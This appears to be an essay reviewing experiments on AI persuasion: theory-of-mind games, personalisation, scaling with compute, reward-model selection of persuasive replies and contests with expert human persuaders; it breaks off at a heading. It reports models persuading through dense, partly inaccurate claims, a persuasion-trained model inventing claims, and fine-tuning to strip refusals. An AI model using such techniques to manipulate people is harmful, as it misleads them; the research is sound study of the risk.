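A few experiments have tested whether persuaders can use what they learn about a target. In the standard test of theory of mind, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and then somebody moves it to a box. The test-taker has to predict where Sally will look when she comes back. Language models often answer correctly, but they could do so just by assuming that people look for things where they left them. Knowing how to change what Sally thinks is a different skill, which psychologists call planning theory of mind.

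*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals on a subject such as AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, for instance safety, the speed of development and public trust. The target likes some of these and dislikes others. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target is missing four. The persuader has to get the target to pick one particular proposal without lying, and so can only choose which true facts to mention.

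Two of the four missing facts will make the target prefer the proposal the persuader wants, and the other two will make the target prefer a different one. The persuader therefore loses by revealing all four facts or none of them.

The target was a bot that always picked the proposal best suited to the preferences the researchers had given it. It answered questions truthfully and accepted everything it was told as true, but it volunteered no information, and flattery had no effect on it. The persuader could see the bot's information and preferences in some games but had to ask about them in the others.

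A persuader who reveals facts at random rarely succeeds in this game. If the persuader reveals six random facts, possibly repeating some, the chance of avoiding both harmful facts is (7/9)⁶, or about 22%. If the persuader avoids them, the chance of having revealed both useful ones is 1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶, or about 34%. The overall chance of success is the product of the two, about 7.5%, and no other number of random facts gives a higher chance.

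When the bot's mind was hidden, the 124 human participants won 29% of their games, about 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI. When the model and the humans could see the bot's mind, the model won 78% of its games and the humans won 22%.

The difference was mostly in asking questions. o1-preview typically disclosed more than two facts in its first message, whereas humans disclosed about one fact every two games and asked more questions. Humans had no wins after one message, but won 20% of games by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models did equally well whether they sent one message or eight, so they gained nothing from the last of the five steps, updating on the reply.

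o1-preview could apparently reason very well from the bot's answers once something made it ask questions. In one variant, the researchers made it choose on every turn between asking about the bot's mind and disclosing a fact. It then won 80% of hidden games, though they ran only 20. Hinting that questions might be useful did not have this effect.

The human score also needs some caution. A few people won every game and others never won. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble understanding the instructions, which required them to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information.

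### Persuading people

In February 2026 the same team published a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, o3, a newer OpenAI model, played the bot game. In the second, people took the bot's place, with preferences the researchers assigned and a bonus for choosing well. In the third, people acted on their own views, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

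| Target | Human persuader, mind hidden | Human persuader, mind shown | o3, mind hidden | o3, mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned preferences | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own views | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

Like its predecessor, o3 struggled against the bot, doing no better than chance when it had to find out what the bot wanted. Yet it persuaded about half of the people in the second experiment while asking fewer than one question every two games. It told them more than four facts per game, compared with two for the human persuaders.

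People were easier to persuade than the bot, partly because they help the persuader. A human target will ask "Which option is best for the environment?", which reveals a preference that the bot would have disclosed only when asked. The researchers also took the transcripts of the hidden games in the second experiment and worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. Both o3 and the human persuaders would have won it over in only 2% of games, so something other than well-aimed information was persuading people.

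The persuaders did not necessarily succeed through trickery. In the second experiment, the human targets practically never made a worse choice for themselves than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they made a better one. Some games contained an option that suited both sides. When two options looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, while a person might go along with what the persuader wanted because they seemed to lose nothing by it. This is cooperation rather than a failure of judgement, though a manipulator could exploit the same habit.

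Rhetoric had more opportunity to work in the third experiment, because people could change their minds about what they valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. That argument would not have worked on the bot, whose preferences were fixed.

Moore and colleagues conclude that effective persuasion doesn't require planning theory of mind, and the results of the hidden games support this. The finding counts against the argument that AI systems will be persuasive because they understand us so well. It fits better with the rival explanation that much of their persuasiveness comes from claim density.

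But a persuader who can manage without reading people may still do better by reading them. The two columns for each kind of persuader compare results with and without being shown the target's mind, which is like being given the results of excellent inference. Human persuaders did not reliably benefit in any of the three experiments. The gain for o3 was very large against the bot and against people with their own views, but uncertain against people with assigned preferences.

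That last result would be strong evidence for the second premise if it were reliable, but it comes from only 23 games with the target's mind hidden and 18 with it shown. The researchers also excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because targets' first choices didn't match their survey answers. When they relaxed this rule, the gain was no longer statistically significant. Most likely, information about a target helps persuaders who are good at working out how to use it, and most people aren't, at least in a complicated game with three proposals and nine effects.

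The kind of target matters too. Moore and colleagues suggest that humans might still outdo o3 against people who examine each argument closely, though they haven't tested this. Someone whose job is to guard passwords, and who has learned to offer no information and check every claim, may behave more like the bot than like a talkative participant in an online study. With such a person, learning what they want may work better than talking a lot. Because o3 dates from April 2025, its failure to ask questions may be weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

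### Changing beliefs without talking

More recent work has found better planning in a setting without conversation. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to give characters in a simulated building particular beliefs by moving people and objects around. To make Olivia falsely believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, the model can bring her into the room, put the clock in the cupboard while she watches, send her out and then take the clock away. Harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Ava thinks the clock is there, or combined several goals that had to hold at once.

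The models attempted 600 tasks. Forty people, who had first passed two simple screening tasks, attempted 15 each using a click-and-drag version. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to beat the humans. However, the humans' results changed less than any model's when the story moved to a different setting, such as from a hotel to a military base.

All the models, like the people, were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of its odds on a true-belief task. If it succeeded on 80% of the true-belief tasks, for example, it would succeed on about 40% of the false-belief ones. Slater and colleagues call this pattern a positive signal for AI safety, but it is a weak one because they also give another possible explanation. Creating a true belief only requires letting someone see what is there, while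 creating a false one also requires controlling what they don't see. The models may have failed because deception took more planning, in which case better planners would fail less.

The experiment also compared acting with answering questions. Each task had a matching version in which the model only read a story and said what the characters believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better at answering than at acting, much as o1-preview was far better when it didn't have to ask. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so on these tasks it showed little of the wide gap that MindGames found between understanding minds and using that understanding.

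These characters are even more compliant than the rational bot, though. They go where the model sends them, believe what they see and never question repeated requests to leave the room. A real person might come back unexpectedly, but the model doesn't have to guess how these characters will react, which is the step that depends most on knowing people.

### Personalisation

If the second premise is right and reading people helps, a message personalised to its recipient should work better than one that isn't. Advertisers and political campaigns use a form of personalisation called microtargeting, in which they divide the public into narrow groups and send each a different message.

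Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, made the idea notorious by boasting that it had used psychological profiles to influence voters in the 2016 US election. Some academic evidence suggests that this kind of targeting can work. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and colleagues described Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. One campaign advertised beauty products to extraverts with a picture of a woman dancing in a crowd and to introverts with a quieter scene. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that didn't.

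Critics, including Dean Eckles and colleagues in 2018, pointed out that Facebook's software selects which users see each advertisement and prioritises those predicted to respond. The people who saw the matching and mismatching versions may therefore have differed in other ways. A 50% increase in purchases can also be very small in absolute terms, since hardly anyone who sees an online advertisement buys anything. If 2 people in 10,000 would have bought the product anyway, a 50% increase adds one more buyer.

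Randomised studies have given mixed results on whether tailoring political messages to the recipient makes them more persuasive. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin et al., 2023) found that tailoring could beat other strategies by 70% or more. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies tested, and using more than one fact about each person didn't help further. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages for 8,587 people. The messages that drew on personal facts changed opinions, but not detectably more than the ones that didn't.

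The best-known evidence on the other side is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. In this study, 900 people in the United States took part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents of each kind received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were about 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without them. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive of the two about 64 times in 100. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not reliably better than a human. Human debaters who received the facts did no better than those who didn't, just as the human persuaders in MindGames got no reliable benefit from seeing the target's mind.

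This is weaker evidence that personalisation makes AI persuasive than people often claim. The plausible range for the 81% figure is 26% to 161%. GPT-4 had a clear advantage over humans when it had facts about the person it was trying to persuade, and an unclear one when it didn't, but this doesn't show a clear difference between the two versions of GPT-4, so the true benefit of the facts could be large or quite small. In AISI's later and much bigger study of about 77,000 people, personalisation had only a small effect.

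Moore and colleagues reanalysed 750 of Salvi's debates to see which styles of argument were associated with success. Messages that relied on the speaker's authority did worse, while appeals to logic and to emotion had no clear association with the outcome. These results are not direct evidence about personalisation, but they give little support to the idea that a persuader could simply pick the right style for each type of person.

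The findings conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons. Matz and colleagues compared matching advertisements partly with deliberately mismatched ones, and an advertisement aimed at extraverts may do worse with an introvert than a bland one. This makes *w* low in the formula and the benefit of a correct guess look large. Personalisation gains much less when the alternative is a strong general argument that works on nearly everyone. As language models write better general arguments, personalisation may come to add less, even though the models are also getting better at personalising.

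How much personalisation helps also depends on the subject. On some questions, the same argument convinces people of all kinds, while on others an argument that persuades one group irritates another. An average over hundreds of political issues could therefore hide a few on which personalisation helps a great deal.

Conversation further complicates the comparison, because a system that starts with no facts about you can still use what you tell it. If you write "as a nurse, I worry about staffing", it can talk about hospitals from then on. Researchers would count it as unpersonalised because they gave it no profile. A small difference between systems with and without profiles may therefore mean that both personalise their responses.

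Perhaps the biggest problem is that most of these studies use little information about each person. Age, education and party are only loosely connected with why someone disagrees about a particular thing. The fraudster would not learn from Daniel's age of 43, his degree and his Labour vote that he doubts the email, let alone that the payment system requires a phone call, but might learn both by reading his inbox.

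## Does persuasion grow with the capability of the AI model?

If intelligence helps people persuade, more capable AI models should persuade better than less capable ones. Experiments with AI can test this over a far wider range of ability than studies of people, because the largest models tested took tens of thousands of times as much computation to train as the smallest.

AI models may become more persuasive as their other abilities improve. Larger models are better at many tasks they weren't specifically trained for, and their training data includes an enormous amount of human argument.

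The other expectation is that persuasion will lag behind skills such as programming. A model learning to program can test its code in seconds, millions of times over. Practising persuasion requires people, who respond slowly and have to be paid. The model could practise on another AI model that plays a person, but it might then learn only how to persuade AI models.

### Three ways to measure a model

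Researchers measure how "big" or "intelligent" a model is in at least three ways. Two of them are parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the model, and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) the model is trained on. Two models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) rank in opposite order on these two measures. Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Qwen1.5-14B has nearly twice as many parameters but was trained on only 4 trillion tokens, so it took less than half the compute.

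General capability means what a model can do, and developers usually measure it with tests of science, mathematics and programming. It depends partly on post-training, which comes after a model's initial training on text and teaches it, for example, to follow instructions or reason step by step. Two versions of a model can therefore have the same parameter count and training compute but differ considerably in capability.

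The argument about manipulation concerns general capability, but the best-controlled experiments vary the number of parameters or the amount of compute, because researchers can change those while giving every model the same post-training.

### Early comparisons

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared five of its Claude models. People rated a claim, such as that emotional AI companions should be regulated, before and after reading an argument of about 250 words. Among both the compact and the larger models, each generation changed opinions more than the one before. The most persuasive model, Claude 3 Opus, did about as well as human writers with no special training. This fits the first expectation, but a new generation usually differs from the last in size, training data and post-training, so the comparison can't show which of these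 changes helped.

The same spring, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of model size in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. They gave all the open-weight models the same post-training, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues, and tested the messages on 25,982 people. A model of average size shifted opinions by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters helped as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. The two leading commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

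Larger models were more persuasive because small models often wrote incoherent text, wandered off the subject or failed to argue for their assigned side. Once the researchers controlled for this, size no longer made a significant difference. The leading models already wrote coherently and stayed on topic every time, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to reach a ceiling soon.

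### The 77,000-person study

A single message gives a persuader no chance to answer objections, so the ceiling on persuasion might be higher in conversation. The AISI experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested this with 76,977 UK adults, who exchanged between two and ten messages with a model and spent nine minutes on average doing so. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

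Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points, with a plausible range of 1.07 to 2.13. Among the models that the researchers post-trained identically, the gain was 1.83 points, which is the best evidence that scale itself makes a model more persuasive.

The two studies found the same kind of relationship, although the 2024 study described its results as "sharply diminishing returns" and the later one reported a reliable gain from scale. In both, multiplying the size of the model by a given factor adds a roughly fixed number of points to its persuasive effect. Whether that is a large gain depends on how quickly developers can keep multiplying the size. If the later study's trend continued indefinitely, adding 10 points would take about two million times as much compute.

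Among models that had received their post-training from their own developers, the gain per tenfold increase was only 0.32 points, and the true figure could easily be zero. Four of these models show why:

| Model | Estimated training compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 points |
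| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 points |

The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than two much larger models. It also beat its earlier version by 3.1 to 3.5 points, depending on the calculation, which is about the gain the trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-future gains in persuasion are more likely to come from post-training than from scale.

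Intelligence may still matter. OpenAI's post-training may have made GPT-4o generally more capable, or just more talkative and readier to assert things. There is some evidence for the second possibility, because the share of its claims that were accurate fell by 12.5 percentage points between the two versions. But developers also use post-training to improve reasoning, so we can't tell from a larger effect of post-training than of compute whether the cause is intelligence or a talent for persuasion.

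### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried post-training aimed specifically at persuasion. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It gave no detectable improvement. The other method used a reward model, which is a model that scores the output of another:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, along with each person's opinion before and after.
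2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read an unfinished conversation and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In new conversations, the persuader drafted at least 12 possible replies at every turn. The reward model scored them, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

This added 2.3 points on average for two open-weight Llama models. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the study, the largest gain from post-training was 51%.

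A small model could match a large one because it sometimes writes a very good reply but can't tell which of its replies that is. Suppose the persuasiveness of its drafts follows a bell curve. The best of 12 drafts will then be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the average draft. A judge that sometimes picks wrongly will capture only part of this, so

expected gain = 1.6 × *r* × *s*,

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and how persuasive the drafts really are, and *s* is the standard deviation of the drafts' persuasiveness. Writing 20 drafts instead of 12 only raises the 1.6 to about 1.9. A better judge or more varied drafts would help more.

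The same reasoning may explain why the reward model added only 0.6 points on average for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that extensive post-training makes a model's replies more alike, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

However, the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o as its judge. The result is still worrying, because people with modest resources can rent a large model or train their own judge, but it doesn't show that a model with 8 billion parameters can persuade that well by itself.

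A more recent experiment did change the small model itself. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a version of the same Llama model that seldom refused requests. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, to overcome its remaining tendency to refuse, and then on persuasive arguments that Anthropic had released with its 2024 study. Last, they used preference optimisation, training the model on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments for the same claim. They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues. Each person read texts from the model after one of these three stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

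Training on persuasive arguments made the model's texts more persuasive. Someone who read them had about a 58% chance of shifting their views further than someone who read texts from the model trained only on conspiracy websites. Preference optimisation added no detectable gain, perhaps because its preference pairs came from the same arguments the model had already been trained on.

The first of these results seems to contradict the larger study, in which imitating successful conversations didn't help. But Dalmiere and colleagues did not test the model before its conspiracy training, which may have made it a worse writer. The persuasive arguments might then have partly reversed that effect. Oddly, GPT-4 moved people no more than the neutral text did, even though it had a persuasive prompt and details about each reader. The experiment was also not preregistered, and I would give its results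 much less weight than those of the 77,000-person study.

### What the extra persuasion consisted of

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The most effective, an instruction to focus on facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a prompt that simply asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques designed with human psychology in mind, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the simple request.

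The best predictor of success was claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the prompt about facts, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

Personalisation had a small benefit, which averaged 0.43 points and never exceeded 1. Some versions had much more information than the participant's age and party, including the participant's written explanation of their opinion.

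As in the o3 experiments, the models seem to have persuaded people without understanding them especially well. Knowledge still matters, since producing 25 relevant claims about a subject requires knowledge of it, or at least the appearance of knowledge. But producing such claims is a different ability from understanding people, and it may be less useful to a fraudster, whose target wants to know whether one particular email is genuine.

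Greater persuasion also came with lower accuracy. An automated check, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% with the prompt about facts and 78% with its other prompts. Choosing replies with the reward model also made the Llama models slightly less accurate. AISI suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material, which would explain the lower accuracy without falsehoods being persuasive in themselves.

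Newer models may have largely escaped this problem. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave GPT-5.6 the same prompt and had it talk with 1,500 UK adults (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The same fact-checking method rated 95.7% of its claims as accurate. They report that GPT-5.6 made 2.9 times as many claims per message as the models in the earlier study, but the earlier average covers all eight prompts, most of which didn't ask for facts. GPT-5.6 made about 8.5 claims per conversation, far fewer than GPT-4o did with the same prompt, though the conversations were also shorter. Its better accuracy may therefore come partly from making fewer claims.

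Opinions moved 12.6 points towards GPT-5.6's side when participants weren't warned about what it was trying to do. This figure isn't comparable with the 10.6 points in the earlier study, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which the earlier models had been especially persuasive, and they had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation.

To estimate how persuasive all these methods could be when combined, Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

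A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

### The models of late 2025

Direct comparisons of more recent models have not shown a simple link with capability. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on university fees for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment they measured how many more people came round to the model's side than in a comparison group:

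| Model | All prompts | Simple request to persuade | Prompt about facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 points | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

They conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that all of these models beat campaign advertisements, while an older model in their previous work only matched such advertisements. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides capability, as they did in Anthropic's comparison.

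The ranking also doesn't follow capability in any obvious way. Grok 4 came last, although its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a very difficult exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-5's effect fell by almost half when the prompt told it to rely on facts, which was the advice that had worked best in the 77,000-person study. A persuader that deeply understood its audience should do well even with poor advice.

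*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. It pooled only three to five studies of each family, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Is there enough feedback to learn from?

The 77,000-person study also lets us roughly estimate the cost of human feedback. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations used to train the reward model would take about 8,400 hours. If participants earned £12 an hour, the rate in the group's later experiments, the conversations would cost about £100,000. A large AI company could afford that many times over, so cost alone is unlikely to limit AI persuasion.

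A bigger difficulty is that each conversation reveals very little about how persuasive a model is. People's opinions move for many reasons, so the result is harder to interpret than whether a proof or program works. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, final opinions typically differed by about 19 points from what the person's starting view and the issue would predict. With that much noise, researchers would need about 5,900 conversations with each of two versions of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between them. A developer could check a few large changes this way, but not the thousands of small ones that make up a training run.

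Companies that run chatbots could get feedback on their persuasiveness without paying for it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some must occasionally write something like "you've convinced me". These remarks are a poor substitute for ratings before and after a conversation, but there could be a great many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues treat such data as dangerous and withheld most of the transcripts from their 2026 experiments, partly because somebody could train a persuasive model on transcripts labelled with their results.

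Testing persuasion on simulated people would be cheaper still, but it is only useful if they respond as real people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue with them and mark the replies that changed their minds. Eight models played the original poster and judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 agreed with the real posters most, but only slightly more than chance. Replies that introduced new material tended to persuade the real posters, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

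*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared each real person with simulated versions of them. The researchers asked 391 people for their opinions before and after reading online comments, then had six models play each person. The simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real people did, but by less, and the models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. Most models had no consistent bias in either direction when given a person's real starting opinion, but they failed altogether without it. More capable models weren't reliably better, since the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

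*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small models on a simulated audience, rewarding them only for changing the listener's belief. Training more than doubled how far the larger model shifted a stubborn listener's belief. It also raised the number of claims that model made up from about one per game to more than six, and encouraged lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Few people would find that line persuasive, but they might well believe the invented claims.

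*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for training persuaders this way. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on one simulated listener and became more persuasive to two others not used in its training, though it still did worse than the leading models. But the new listeners were also language models, and Chen, Chen and Li found that models agree with one another much more than they agree with people, so the improvement might not carry over to human listeners.

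Better simulations, such as the one Moore and colleagues built, could change this. A developer could also train a model mostly on conversations with simulated people and use fewer real conversations to correct what it learned. The reward model in the 77,000-person study was a simple version of this approach, because it was trained on data from real people and could then score any number of new replies without them.

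## How AI compares with expert human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. It pooled seven of the handful of experiments that had compared the two by mid-2025, with 17,422 participants in total. AI led by 0.02 standard deviations, which means that someone who heard from the AI had about a 50.6% chance of ending up more persuaded than someone who heard from a human. The plausible range ran from a slight human lead to a slight AI lead.

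Results varied considerably between experiments, and the researchers estimated that about three-quarters of the variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than from chance. They examined whether the AI model, the subject, or the use of a conversation instead of a single message could explain those differences. None of the three had a clear effect by itself, but together they accounted for 82% of the real differences. With the other two factors held constant, AI did about half a standard deviation better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages, and it did better on health than on politics.

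The 82% figure is fragile, as the researchers warn. They estimated six numbers from only twelve results, and the three causes overlapped. All five results for the GPT-3 family came from single messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. In the same calculation, the GPT-3 models came out more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Conversation probably does make AI more persuasive, since it did in AISI's 77,000-person study, but the meta-analysis adds little to that evidence.

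Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) took particular care to motivate the human persuaders in one of the seven experiments, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were rewarded for correct answers. A chat partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. Human partners earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner was pushing 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when the partner was human.

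If the partners had no influence, both figures would be about 50%, because someone who gets 70% of the questions right alone would agree with 70% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones. Claude therefore moved people by about 17.5 percentage points and the humans by about 10, a larger relative difference than the one between the raw percentages. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, but the humans' did not. Liu and colleagues noticed that Claude expressed more conviction than the humans and suggest this may explain its lead.

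### Looking for humans who could win

Members of the public earning a bonus are still amateurs, so Hackenburg and colleagues sought better opponents for their 2026 comparison. They recruited 295 human persuaders for four experiments. Some were ordinary online participants, and others had won a four-round persuasion tournament that the researchers held to find talented amateurs. The team also recruited world championship debaters, who each practised on real participants for about an hour and a half, and 19 professional canvassers, who approach strangers on behalf of causes. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

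To motivate the human persuaders, the researchers offered £1,000 bonuses and paid the canvassers £140 an hour. They also let the experts choose their issues and research them in advance.

In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and the researchers told all of them to rely on information.

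AI beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 points |
| World championship debaters | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |

The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, so AI was nearly twice as persuasive as they were.

The skilled debaters were about 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary participants, but AI beat the debaters by more than that. The canvassers had long experience but were no more persuasive than the tournament winners, who were amateurs. Canvassers learn to persuade face to face, and much of what they know about tone of voice or when to smile is useless in a text chat.

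In some experiments, people were slightly more likely to drop out if their partner was human. That could have distorted the results, but AI still outperformed humans when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The debaters might have lost because they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave them a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments, but the AI still won.

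The researchers then handicapped the AI. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the humans wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. Over six replies, roughly a typical conversation, a participant would read about 1,760 words from the AI, compared with about 320 from a human while spending nine and a half minutes waiting.

Making an AI wait is easy, but the models were bad at keeping to a word limit. The researchers therefore adjusted the limit every day so that the average would come out right by the end. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, the new limit is

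(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If they wanted an average of 51 words and the model had averaged 61 over the first half of the conversations, they would ask for 41 in the second half.

When the AI had to roughly match the debaters' reply length and writing speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

### Why claims seem to matter

The slower AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7 points, and it seemed more human to them.

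Claim density, or how many claims each group of humans or version of the AI typically made, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). It predicted persuasiveness among the human groups as well as among the versions of the AI. After the researchers took the number of claims into account, they could not detect any remaining difference between AI and humans, which leaves little for a confident style to explain, at least in arguments about policy.

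The claims did not have to be accurate to persuade. Counting only the accurate claims gave a worse prediction (R² of 0.75) than counting all of them. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A participant who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can hardly check them all, and may judge mainly by how much the persuader seems to know.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, is more optimistic. He argues that if people need facts before they will change their minds, then what they can be persuaded of ultimately depends on what someone can reasonably claim about reality. His argument is less reassuring because accurate claims did not predict persuasion better than claims in general. True claims can also mislead by omission, as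 when an estate agent doesn't mention a nearby nightclub.

The R² of 0.89 describes averages for whole groups. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so claim density would be a much poorer guide to any single conversation. When the researchers handicapped the AI, they also changed the speed and length of its replies, not just the number of claims. Both could affect persuasion, since a longer reply can answer more of a person's objections and an instant one gives them less time to get distracted.

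Other experiments fit this explanation less well. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, GPT-5.6 was persuasive with a median of only 7 claims per conversation. The issues were unusually favourable to AI, but persuasion is very unlikely to require 37 claims.

People may also respond to more than information when they take advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss some of their answers with an adviser. In one experiment, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers, who were other participants, 65% of the time. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. But the researchers did not randomly assign advisers to use flattery, and it may be easier to compliment someone who is already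 starting to agree.

### Is there room for more?

Techdirt expects AI to become more persuasive because its knowledge and speed keep improving. Speed can't help much more, since replies already arrive in under a second. More claims might help, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 20 claims to 40 adds only as much as going from 10 to 20.

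Going from 12 claims to 37 roughly triples the number, and the AI would have to triple it again, to about 114, for the same gain. At its usual rate of about two claims per 100 words, that would mean some 5,400 words, which would take the participant more than twenty minutes to read without a break. Few people would read that much about the two-child benefit cap. A model could still improve by choosing better claims or putting them more briefly, but readers will eventually lose patience if it just keeps adding more.

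### Asking for money

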